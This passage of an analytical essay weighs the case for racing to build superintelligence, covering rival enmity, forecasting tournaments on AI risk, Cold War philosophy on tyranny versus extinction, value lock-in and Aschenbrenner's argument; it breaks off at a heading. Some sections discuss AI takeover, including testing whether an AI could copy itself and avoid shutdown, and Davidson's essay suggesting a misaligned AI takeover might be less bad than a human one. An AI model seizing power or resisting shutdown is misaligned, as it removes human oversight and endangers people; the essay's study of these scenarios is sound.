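Aumann's theorem also has demanding conditions. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies several assumptions that his proof needs but his statement of the theorem leaves out. For example, it must be common knowledge that both people started from the same prior and that both revise their beliefs in the standard way. Rival governments are unlikely to meet these conditions. They keep secrets, and each might exaggerate the danger to persuade the other to slow down, so a government that publishes an estimate of 40 per cent may not believe it.

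### Taking enmity apart

It would be a mistake to treat the risk of disaster as the factual part of the argument and enmity as the evaluative part. Most of what goes into a high enmity is a set of predictions about the rival:

1. Would the rival gain decisive power by finishing first?
2. Would it use that power to dominate other countries?
3. Would its rule last?
4. How bad would lasting rule of that kind be?

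There is some evidence on the first three questions, though not much yet. Rendall and colleagues, for instance, report arguments that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, and that espionage could quickly erase any lead. Only the fourth question is purely about values, and only once people agree on what the regime's rule would be like, including factual matters such as how many people it would imprison.

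Suppose, for simplicity, that a rival's victory does no harm unless it leads to lasting domination. This ignores the harm done by short-lived tyrannies. Enmity is then the product of the three probabilities and the badness of lasting domination, on a scale where disaster is 1. An official called Clarke thinks each step is 90 per cent likely, given the one before, but that the rival's domination would be only 0.3 times as bad as disaster. His colleague Moreno thinks each step is 60 per cent likely, but that the rival's domination would be as bad as disaster.

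| | Chance of each step | Badness of lasting rule | Enmity | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | 90% | 0.3 | 0.22 | 23% |
| Moreno | 60% | 1 | 0.22 | 23% |
| Clarke, if he accepts Moreno's predictions | 60% | 0.3 | 0.06 | 14% |
| Moreno, if she accepts Clarke's predictions | 90% | 1 | 0.73 | 66% |

Clarke and Moreno could work together for years without noticing that they disagree, since they accept almost exactly the same risk. But if they came to agree that each step was 90 per cent likely, Moreno would accept nearly three times as much danger as Clarke. More information about a rival doesn't necessarily bring people's policies closer together. It may reveal a difference in values that their different predictions had hidden.

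How bad the rival's rule would be also depends on whose welfare the official counts. *Against racing to AGI* distinguishes a self-interested case for racing, which considers what defeat would do to the official's own country, from a moral case, which requires the country's victory to be much better for the whole world. A patriotic official may have high enmity on the first basis and low enmity on the second. Forecasts of the rival's behaviour will not settle a disagreement between two officials over which basis to use.

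### When forecasters try to persuade each other

Factual disagreements about AI can be hard to settle too. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) estimated various threats to humanity. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the 169 participants had incentives to persuade one another and exchanged millions of words, but their estimates barely converged. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Their estimates for a wider category of AI catastrophe were 12 and 2.13 per cent.

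Different expectations for the next few years didn't seem to explain the gap. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, a modest difference compared with their disagreement over extinction. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, earlier than either group expected.

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the arguments. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in discussion with eleven people who were worried about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project,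 and the typical worried participant spent 31. Participants wrote to each other on a forum, made forecasts, and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first estimate) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
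| Human misuse of AI causes a large fall in wellbeing by 2100 | 4% | 2% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Persuasion explains little of even the small movement in the top two rows. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their differences either.

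Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by about 2030, would change their forecasts the most. They and the researchers proposed about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In a typical pair, a sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and a worried participant put it at 22.9 per cent. If testers found those abilities, the worried participant's estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent and the sceptic's would barely change, so they would disagree more. If testers found nothing, the worried participant's estimate would drop to 19.4 per cent. Weighing the two possibilities, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly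 5 per cent.

A different question would probably widen the disagreement. It asked whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimates of catastrophe had halved. If they did, a typical worried participant would cut an estimate of 30 per cent to 15, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all, because the two groups didn't trust the same people. That would narrow the gap, but both groups thought it unlikely to happen, so the expected result was wider disagreement.

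Longer-term expectations explained more of the gap. The typical worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical sceptic by 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences reflected broader views of the world. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the worried participants thought of how large mammals died out when humans arrived.

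Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement, short-term expectations, long-term expectations, and general worldviews. They didn't consider how bad participants thought the outcomes would be. Their definition of existential catastrophe covered only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people in a rich world wouldn't qualify. Two participants could therefore give the same forecast even if one thought a rival's rule worse than extinction and the other thought it tolerable. The survey item closest to such rule concerned human misuse of AI reducing wellbeing, and the sceptics gave it a slightly higher probability than the worried participants.

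One sceptic did raise the question of thresholds, and thought that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, because both were much too high. Someone with that view agrees with the worried participants about what to do, despite disagreeing with them about the odds. The two governments, after accepting the estimate of 40 per cent, agree about the odds but still disagree about what to do.

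A disagreement can therefore be about facts even if years of argument haven't settled it. Stubbornness is common among researchers, even though their disputes are mostly about facts. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether working with an opponent had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers.

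### When values shape estimates

The calculations so far treat a person's estimate of the danger and their feelings about the rival as separate inputs, but in practice one can influence the other. Psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for the habit of judging both the risks and the benefits of something by whether it feels good or bad overall.

In an experiment from 2000, researchers gave people information about the risks or benefits of technologies such as nuclear power, then asked them to judge both. Participants who learned that a technology was more beneficial tended to think it less risky, even though the information hadn't mentioned risk. The correlation between the two judgements was −0.74 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), with a wide margin of uncertainty from −0.92 to −0.30. Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Risky Therefore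 Not Beneficial*, using larger samples and three technologies, and again found a strong inverse relationship. This time, though, telling people that a technology had few benefits didn't make them think it riskier.

In reality, useful technologies can also be dangerous, and building superintelligence first might be both extremely valuable and extremely risky. A leader who badly wants to beat a rival may see winning as a great benefit and, for that reason alone, estimate a lower risk of disaster. The optimistic government's 5 per cent estimate could then partly reflect its feelings. The participants in these experiments were not in a race, so we can only guess how large any such effect would be on a head of state. In the original experiments, however, time pressure strengthened the inverse relationship, which is a reason for concern about decisions made in a race.

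People's politics and general outlook are also linked to how they judge risk. *The Role of Affect and Worldviews as Orienting Dispositions* (Peters and Slovic, 1996) found that worldviews and emotional associations each helped to predict how risky people thought nuclear power was. Some psychologists argue that people who are good at reasoning use that ability selectively to defend beliefs they value, an idea that *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) tested again. If they are right, giving an able official more technical data may only give them more material to defend a conclusion they already want.

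Motivated reasoning can make people overestimate danger as well as underestimate it. Karger and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants in the 2022 tournament may have looked for evidence to confirm their views, especially on distant questions where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* argued that AI safety researchers had a particular reason for bias, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right. Superforecasters had much less to lose by changing their minds. People who build AI for a living, however, stand to lose money and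 status if the danger turns out to be large.

Even well-defended beliefs sometimes change. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier research in which an AI system talked with people about conspiracy theories they believed, using evidence chosen to answer each person's own reasons. These conversations produced a large and lasting drop in belief. Many researchers had assumed that such beliefs met psychological needs and were almost immune to evidence. The comparison with AI risk is imperfect because much is known about past conspiracies and very little about superintelligence.

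### Questions that help to separate them

The simplest test is probably to ask an actor in advance what evidence would change its course. Adversarial collaborations use a version of this test, in which both sides are supposed to agree beforehand on what kinds of data would change each side's mind. The optimistic government might name a credible risk estimate above 22 per cent. The hostile government, if it were candid, would be more likely to name evidence about its rival, such as signs that any lead would be brief. A government that could name nothing might feel extreme enmity towards its rival, or it might be racing for money or prestige and using the rival as an excuse.

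Hypothetical questions can then change one feature at a time. Would the government still race if the rival's rule were certain to end after ten years? Would it race if an ally were about to win instead? If the answer changes, the policy depends on the government's belief about that feature. If even an ally's victory would be intolerable, the objection isn't really to the rival's political system.

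A government's spending is better evidence of why it is racing than its answers to questions. A technique that halved the risk of disaster from racing would be worth about 2 points to the optimistic government and 19 to the hostile one, on a scale where victory is worth 100 points more than disaster. The hostile government would value it more because it believes it is running a far larger risk. A racing government that spends heavily on safety is therefore more likely to be alarmed about the technology than complacent. Low spending is harder to interpret, since officials may believe that no available technique works.

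An offer of a reliable mutual halt would also tell the two governments apart, since hostility to a rival makes such a halt more attractive. If each values the halt at 0.7, the optimistic government should refuse it, because at a 5 per cent risk it values racing at 0.87. The hostile government should accept, because at a 60 per cent risk it values racing at only 0.26.

Governments may also mislead anyone who asks, exaggerating their hostility to win concessions or playing down a technical danger to reassure investors. If each government recorded what it expects before the evidence arrives, it would be harder to invent a new justification afterwards. The record should include the government's estimate of the risk its rival would run alone. Otherwise, a government that promised to stop at 40 per cent and then carried on could say that its view of the rival had changed, and nobody could check.

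## Could permanent rule by a hostile power be worse than human extinction?

Moreno, the official, thought lasting domination by her country's rival would be as bad as disaster, a judgement that no forecast could confirm or refute. Philosophers debated much the same question during the Cold War, when they argued over whether Soviet rule would be as bad as nuclear war. One difficulty is that "worse" can mean worse for the defeated nation, for everyone now alive, or for the whole future, including people not yet born.

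McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, kept these standards apart when arguing that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons than to continue its existing policy. He thought nuclear war was worse than Soviet domination by every one of these standards. He reasoned that most people in Soviet-dominated countries found life worth living, and that most Americans probably would too. Anyone who didn't could still choose to die, whereas a war would kill people who wanted to live. Even someone who cares mainly about liberty should therefore prefer Soviet domination, because it leaves individuals this choice. This argument from choice is weaker against a regime that could watch everyone constantly and prevent suicide, and it never applied to small children.

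A government might reply that conquest is as bad as extinction for a nation, because a nation without independence no longer exists. That may be true of the state, but citizens can survive conquest, so the two outcomes are hardly equally bad for them.

Extinction looks even worse when we count everyone now alive, since it would also kill the victor's citizens and people in neutral countries. McMahan suggested that Soviet domination might be no worse than existing conditions for much of the world. He asked whether his readers would rather be dissidents in Poland or in Iran under the Shah, an American ally.

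McMahan thought it far more important that later generations exist than that they escape Soviet rule, "especially since Soviet domination could not be expected to last forever". His argument depends heavily on Soviet rule being temporary, which his opponents had already questioned.

### Russell, Hook and Jaspers

In 1958 the American magazine *The New Leader* published an exchange between the philosophers Bertrand Russell, who helped found Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and Sidney Hook, an American anti-communist. Russell held that year that communist domination would be a lesser evil than human extinction if those were the only alternatives left. Hook's contributions included an article called "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

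Russell gave his main reason in a chapter called "Liberty or Death?" in *Has Man a Future?* (1961). He argued that even if communism were as bad as its worst enemies believed, later generations could improve it. People had in time reformed or swept away many dreadful tyrannies, but nobody could reform a world of corpses. When the American revolutionary Patrick Henry demanded liberty or death, his death might have helped win liberty for others. Russell thought a nuclear war couldn't do that, because the best it could leave behind was a harsh despotism with strict rationing.

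Russell's second objection was about who gets to decide. In a passage from his 1959 book on nuclear war, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter*, he conceded that abstract argument could not easily refute the view that having no world at all would be better than having a communist one. But he thought people who held this view should question their right to impose it on everyone else through "the infliction of the death penalty upon all of them". He added in *Has Man a Future?* that the inhabitants of India and Africa wished only to be left alone.

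Hook (1962) restated his position in *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium in the magazine *Partisan Review*. Most of his case rested on factual claims. He called it absurd to suppose that the West had to choose between war and surrender, since it was then doing neither. He was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the West was ready to fight one. He also argued that giving up nuclear weapons wouldn't guarantee survival, because a communist China might later fight the Soviet Union, leaving the West "both Red and Dead". If war did come, he thought it dogmatic to predict that it would kill everyone.

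Someone could accept all of this and still agree with Russell that extinction is worse than communism. Hook's values are clearer in his attack on survival at any price. He asked why anyone had to die fighting Hitler if the fear of a nuclear holocaust justifies surrender. Those who died might ask why they gave their lives to resist evils that the survivors now found tolerable.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the people who died fighting Hitler could expect others to live on in freedom. McMahan makes this point about patriotic sacrifice in general. People may risk death for their country on the assumption that it will outlive them, so their willingness to risk their own lives doesn't imply that they would all be willing to risk everyone's. Hannah Arendt, in a passage collected by the quotation site WIST, found this difference so obvious that she suspected those who ignored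 it of bad faith. She was equally critical of the reverse slogan, "better red than dead".

Hook's best reply to Russell concerned the hope that people would eventually overthrow a tyranny. Resistance movements against Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or still fighting. Hook argued that a communist government with the only nuclear weapons on earth could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or face immediate destruction. People would then comply for the same reasons they had disarmed. No tyranny in the historical record Russell relied on had that kind of power.

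Karl Jaspers was a German philosopher whom the Nazis had removed from his university post. In a passage from *The Question of German Guilt*, reproduced in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, he imagined a dictatorship taking over the English-speaking countries from within, leaving nobody outside to liberate anyone. He still believed that humanity could not be enslaved forever, but called this a very distant comfort.

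In his later book on the atomic bomb, published in English as *The Future of Mankind*, Jaspers treated total rule as a danger comparable to the bomb's threat to life itself, since it could end any life worth living. According to Andrén, he thought humanity's extermination was the most likely outcome and looked to treaties limiting the sovereignty of states to prevent it. Jaspers gave no formula for choosing between the two dangers, but hoped for a change of heart that would spare people the choice.

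### Choosing between two disasters

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed a rule for a superpower that must choose between a smaller risk of nuclear war, the greater disaster, and a larger risk of domination by its rival, the lesser one. He assumed that the superpower could rank these outcomes and their probabilities but had no reliable numbers for them, which in his view ruled out an ordinary expected-utility calculation. Under his Disaster Avoidance Principle, which McMahan quotes and disputes, the superpower should minimise the total probability of disaster, whichever disaster it is. Kavka concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible.

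Suppose that deterrence carries a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war and a 2 per cent chance of Soviet domination, while disarmament carries a 1 per cent chance of war and a 30 per cent chance of domination. The total chance of disaster is 12 per cent under deterrence and 31 per cent under disarmament, so Kavka's rule favours deterrence. But the rule doesn't account for how much worse one disaster is than the other, and if domination is less than about a third as bad as war, disarmament has the lower expected harm.

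McMahan also doubted that someone who could only rank the chances could apply the rule. If the chance of domination were 11 per cent instead of 30 under disarmament, and 9 per cent instead of 2 under deterrence, the four probabilities would stay in the same order. But the totals would be 19 per cent for deterrence and 12 per cent for disarmament, so the rule would give the opposite answer.

McMahan preferred a higher chance of the less bad outcome and a lower chance of the very bad one, as long as the increase wasn't significantly larger than the decrease. That favours disarmament only if giving up nuclear weapons would not greatly increase the danger of domination. He argued that it wouldn't, partly because the Soviet Union would struggle to control a large and hostile American population, and partly because its threats would drive other countries to build nuclear weapons.

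Kavka's rule agrees with expected utility when extinction and subjection are equally bad. The self-interested state in Katzke and Futerman's example in effect followed this rule when it built superintelligence because doing so carried the lower total risk of a worst case. If extinction is much worse than subjection, the rule will often recommend taking too much risk of extinction.

### If the tyranny never ended

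Russell and McMahan both relied on tyrannies being temporary. Without that assumption, a hostile regime belongs in the same broad category as extinction. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, from 2002, covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as its premature extinction, and his examples include a repressive global regime. He later sorted existential risks into four classes:

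- human extinction
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity
- flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that is irreparably bad
- subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity in a good way and then loses what it has gained

A world tyranny would be an example of permanent stagnation if it suppressed technology, and of flawed realisation if it mastered technology and used it to oppress people.

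The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" in *The Precipice* (2020) for a civilisation that survives in a terrible form it cannot escape. Such a world could result from competition that nobody wanted, from a mistaken ideal that most people shared, or from a few people imposing it on everyone else, which is usually how a rival's permanent tyranny would arise.

Two outcomes in the same category can differ in how bad they are. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions compare each outcome with the best future humanity could have had, and an outcome can lose nearly all of that value and still be better than extinction. Suppose a free future is worth 1, extinction 0, and permanent subjection 0.05 because lives under it are barely worth living. Enmity is then 0.95. With the earlier inputs (a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent risk from the rival alone), the threshold against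 unilateral restraint is about 93 per cent, even though the tyranny is better than extinction.

In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan worried that technology could help a totalitarian regime last by removing the weaknesses that ended those of the 20th century. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed after less committed leaders took over. Longer lives would postpone succession, and better surveillance and psychological screening would expose disloyal officials. A world government would also have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours to embarrass it.

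In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill generalised the worry to value lock-in, in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. The values needn't be a tyrant's. Confucianism remained influential for some two thousand years after China's Han dynasty adopted it, and a society could make a sincere moral mistake permanent in the same way.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, explain how advanced AI might extend this kind of persistence. They argue that AI would make it possible to preserve detailed descriptions of values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Human dictators die, and each generation of followers interprets the founder's wishes a little differently, but computers can store many identical copies of instructions and correct any copy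 that changes. If AI systems also staffed the army and the police, the regime would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse orders.

### Reasons to doubt that it would last

The argument for lock-in does not establish permanent tyranny. In *Value lock-in notes*, Riedel (2021) makes the argument depend on AI systems keeping stable goals, and nobody has shown that a system can keep the same goals for a million years while continuing to learn. *What is lock-in?* explains that Riedel's definition also requires a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A rival might win the race and dominate its neighbours for decades without becoming a singleton.

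Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he named lock-in as one of the weak points in that argument. He called his own discussion hand-wavy and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues have since written one, but their conclusions are about what would be technologically feasible. For lock-in to happen, rulers would also have to want permanence, agree on what to make permanent, and give up the chance to change their minds later.

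Fear of disaster and fear of permanent defeat are also in tension. To lock in its values, a rival would have to align its AI systems so well that they still did what it wanted thousands of generations later. If alignment is as hard as people who worry about disaster believe, the rival is more likely to lose control of its systems than to rule through them forever. The two fears are consistent, since a rival might succeed by luck, but stronger reasons to fear disaster are usually reasons to give less weight to permanent defeat.

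History is a poor guide to whether a tyranny could be permanent. Every past tyranny ended or changed, but none controlled the whole world or had AI systems to enforce its orders. Hook's objection to Russell is therefore stronger for superintelligence than it was for Soviet missiles. The reasonable conclusion is probably that a permanent tyranny is possible and that nobody knows how likely it is.

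### A small chance of recovery each century

A tyranny can last a very long time without being permanent, and the difference matters a lot. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for another 10,000 centuries, or a million years, with the same number of people in each century. A free century is worth 1 and a century without people is worth 0. A hostile regime takes over the world, with a fixed chance each century that it falls and freedom returns for good.

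If the tyranny has a 1 per cent chance of ending each century, it has an even chance of surviving for almost 7,000 years, which is longer than recorded history. Its expected length is 100 centuries, which leaves 9,900 of the 10,000 centuries for freedom. Extinction would be the better outcome only if life under the regime were more than 99 times as bad as free life is good.

| Chance of recovery each century | Expected centuries of tyranny | Enmity if life under it is half as good as free life | Enmity if life under it is as bad as free life is good |
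|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 6,321 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| None | 10,000 | 0.5 | 2 |

Enmity is above 1 only in the last column, and only when the chance of recovery is close to zero. Russell's argument therefore works well even for regimes far more durable than any he knew of.

This argument is weaker if humanity doesn't have a million years ahead. With only 100 centuries left and a 1 per cent chance of recovery in each, the tyranny would last about 63 centuries on average, and enmity in the last column would be 1.27. Recovery also does little for people now alive, since hardly any of them would live to see it. A leader who cares only about the present population should judge the regime by how it would treat them.

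Nobody knows which row of the table describes a real rival, so an actor has to average over them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the tyranny would be permanent and a 90 per cent chance that it would have a 1 per cent chance of falling each century. If life under it is as bad as free life is good, enmity is about 0.22, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility of permanence. The chance of permanence would have to be about 50 per cent for enmity to exceed 1. But if life under the regime is ten times as bad as free life is good, a 10 per cent chance is enough. Doubts about permanence are therefore a strong reply to someone who fears an oppressive regime, but less so if the fear is of endless torture.

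### Three ways of valuing the future

These calculations follow the total view in ethics, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, a permanent tyranny is worse than extinction only if the bad in its subjects' lives outweighs the good overall. Misery among a minority may not be enough. Most people under some very bad governments have still found life worth living, and a regime with superintelligence could easily feed and house its subjects. But it might have no use for them, and they would then depend on its goodwill.

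On the total view, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. It implies that a tyranny could make up for its oppression by having enough subjects. McMahan tried to avoid this by treating the quality of life and the number of lives as separate values, and by holding that below a certain quality of life, no increase in numbers can make up for a further loss of quality. He thought additional lives worth living had some value even below that level. His view can therefore rank a huge, dreary tyranny below any flourishing world without ranking it below a world with no people.

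Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Extinction deprives the living of their remaining years and of the hope that others will continue their work, but it isn't bad for people who never exist. A tyranny also isn't bad for most of its future subjects if their lives are worth living, because they wouldn't have existed without it. As Parfit pointed out, a change as large as world domination would affect which couples met and when they conceived, so in time it would change who was born. The comparison then depends on the interests of the present generation, most of whom would probably rather live under a tyrant than die.

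The answer changes if future people's lives are worse than not existing, because they would have a complaint about being born. Happy people who lived after the tyranny fell wouldn't offset that complaint, since nobody is harmed by never existing. With a 1 per cent chance of recovery each century, there are 9,900 expected centuries of freedom to weigh against 100 of misery on the total view. On a person-affecting view, only the misery and the losses of the living may count, so Russell's hope of recovery has much less force.

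McMahan rejected this view because of its implications in other cases. Suppose a society can adopt a policy that slightly benefits people now but greatly lowers the quality of life in the distant future. The policy changes who is born, so it makes none of those later people worse off, yet choosing it still seems wrong. He also argued that if creating a miserable person harms that person, creating a happy person must benefit that person, and that such benefits matter morally.

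Suffering-focused ethics gives special priority to preventing suffering, so a tyranny is more likely to count as worse than extinction. Suppose that 90 per cent of a regime's subjects have lives worth 0.5, and the other 10 per cent, perhaps prisoners, have lives worth −3. The average is 0.15, so the regime is slightly better than extinction, which has a value of 0. If suffering counts double, the average falls to −0.15 and the regime is worse.

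Stronger versions of this view don't help the case for racing. If *only* suffering counts, a painless extinction is also better than victory by one's own side, because every free society contains some suffering. Someone who believed this would have no reason to risk anything for national victory as such. They would also need to know what would follow extinction, since an AI system that killed everyone might create other minds that could suffer.

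### Freedom above survival

Someone can also hold that life without freedom is worse than no life, even if the people living it disagree. Hook said human freedom was at stake in the Cold War, including the freedom to say no to tyranny. Someone who ranked this freedom above everything else could consider permanent subjection worse than extinction without claiming that the subjects were miserable.

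The weakness of this argument is that killing people for the sake of their liberty overrides their own choice if they would rather live. McMahan made this objection to the Cold War version, and it doesn't depend on communist rule being mild. The best reply is probably that the subjects' preferences might not be their own, because a sufficiently powerful regime could train them from birth to love it. But even under such a regime, some people's preferences might be entirely sincere.

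A person can refuse to submit to a tyrant without judging that extinction would be better. A prisoner, for example, may refuse to betray her friends, even under threat of death, without thinking that the world would be better if everyone died. Hook's examples of people who resisted Hitler support the right to refuse, but they give much less support to a right to risk the lives of people who have not made the same choice.

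### Human and AI tyrants

The comparison so far has been between hostile rule and extinction, but an AI disaster need not kill everyone or leave nothing of value behind. A misaligned AI system might take over the world, and it might or might not run it badly. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether that would be worse than a person or small group using AI to take over. The essay was also published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

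Davidson first compares the average AI system with the average human, and he expects the AI system to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still does, whereas developers try to reward AI systems for being honest and kind and can monitor them far more closely.

But an average system wouldn't seize power, so he then considers what kind of AI or person would. A successful AI takeover would suggest that safety training had failed, though it might have failed only to make the system accept human control and still given it fairly good values otherwise. A human who took over the world would probably be unusually ruthless, and people can be vengeful or sadistic in ways that seem less likely in a machine. But some dictators are cruel mainly to keep power, and might become kinder once nobody could threaten them.

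Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad. His main reservation is that future training may consist largely of automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward efficiency and success more than kindness. An AI with such goals might fill the future with things that have almost no value to humans.

The essay is mostly about what the victor would do with the long-term future. Its argument is much less reassuring for people now alive, because an AI system with tolerable values might still kill or displace them, whereas a human dictator usually wants subjects. The essay also compares AI with individuals ruthless enough to seize the world, who may be worse than the government of a rival country. If Davidson is right, though, some AI disasters are less bad than extinction. Someone who fears a human tyrant may then have an enmity above 1 without believing that any regime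 could be worse than extinction.

Hook's reasoning applies to tyrants of any nationality. He trusted his own side partly because the United States, when it had a monopoly on atomic weapons, did not use it to impose its will on the Soviet Union and offered to surrender it to an international organisation. This is evidence of restraint, but the monopoly lasted only four years and never gave the United States control of the world. Russell listed Western crimes against liberty in Cuba, Guatemala and British Guiana, and expected that more would seem justified in the cause of liberty as tensions rose. In 1945, Jaspers warned of a dictatorship arising inside the countries that had just defeated Hitler.

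The scale used so far gives an actor's own safe victory a value of 1, which assumes it won't end in tyranny. Suppose permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction and the rival's victory has a 60 per cent chance of producing it. If the actor's own victory carried no such risk, enmity would be 0.6 and, with the earlier inputs, the threshold against unilateral restraint would be 53 per cent. If the actor's own victory has a 30 per cent chance of ending in tyranny, enmity drops to 0.43 and the threshold to 38 per cent. If both sides were equally likely to become tyrants, enmity would be 0, however bad permanent tyranny might be.

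## Does the case for racing hold on its own premises?

Most people who argue for racing think their own side is much less likely than its rival to become a tyranny. Many of them also admit that AI could end in disaster, so their case is worth testing on its own terms.

### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead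 of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its missiles and submarines.

He believed that China could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. If it won, its leaders could use machine soldiers and police to make their rule permanent.

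Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and democracies set the rules for its use. In the other, the United States has done neither, China is only a few months behind, and authoritarian governments use AI to automate repression. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its evidence carefully but doesn't make the argument wrong.

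The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the government's *AI Action Plan* web page, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) describes the plan as a green light for industry to move as fast as it wants in the name of global competition.

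These documents describe different prizes. Aschenbrenner expected the winner to dominate everyone else, whereas Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and expects a continuing contest. Setting global standards is a reason to want to be ahead, but it could hardly justify a serious chance of human extinction. Only something like Aschenbrenner's version, in which second place means subjection, could justify a large risk. It has four premises:

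1. Powerful AI is near.
2. Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. It matters greatly who that is.
4. The rival is racing, or soon will be.

Aschenbrenner also claimed that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe.

### Near, but perhaps not decisive

The first premise, that powerful AI is near, is the strongest. Rendall and colleagues note that experts surveyed in 2023 saw a 50 per cent chance of AI outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047, and that many people now expect this within a decade. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. But if powerful AI is near, researchers also have less time to learn how to control it.

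The second premise is weaker. The armies in the Gulf War were decades apart in technology, while rivals in an AI race might be only months apart. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 without being able to dominate one at level 29. They also doubt that anyone could keep a large lead, because rivals can copy a model by training on its outputs, or steal it. They rate AI companies' cybersecurity at two or three on a five-point scale, where five means being able to withstand the best-resourced states.

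A better model also doesn't produce weapons by itself. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that AI-driven drones still require minerals, factories, energy and trained military units, and that the United States could have the best model while China had AI at work in more factories. Aschenbrenner's answer was that superintelligence would solve robotics and set off an industrial explosion. This is possible, but factories take time to build, and a rival that saw them going up would have time to respond.

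His warning about theft also undermines his second premise. If Chinese spies can take whatever American companies invent, the companies cannot build a decisive lead. He therefore wanted them to protect their secrets, but succeeding at that would create a different problem.

### The Manhattan trap

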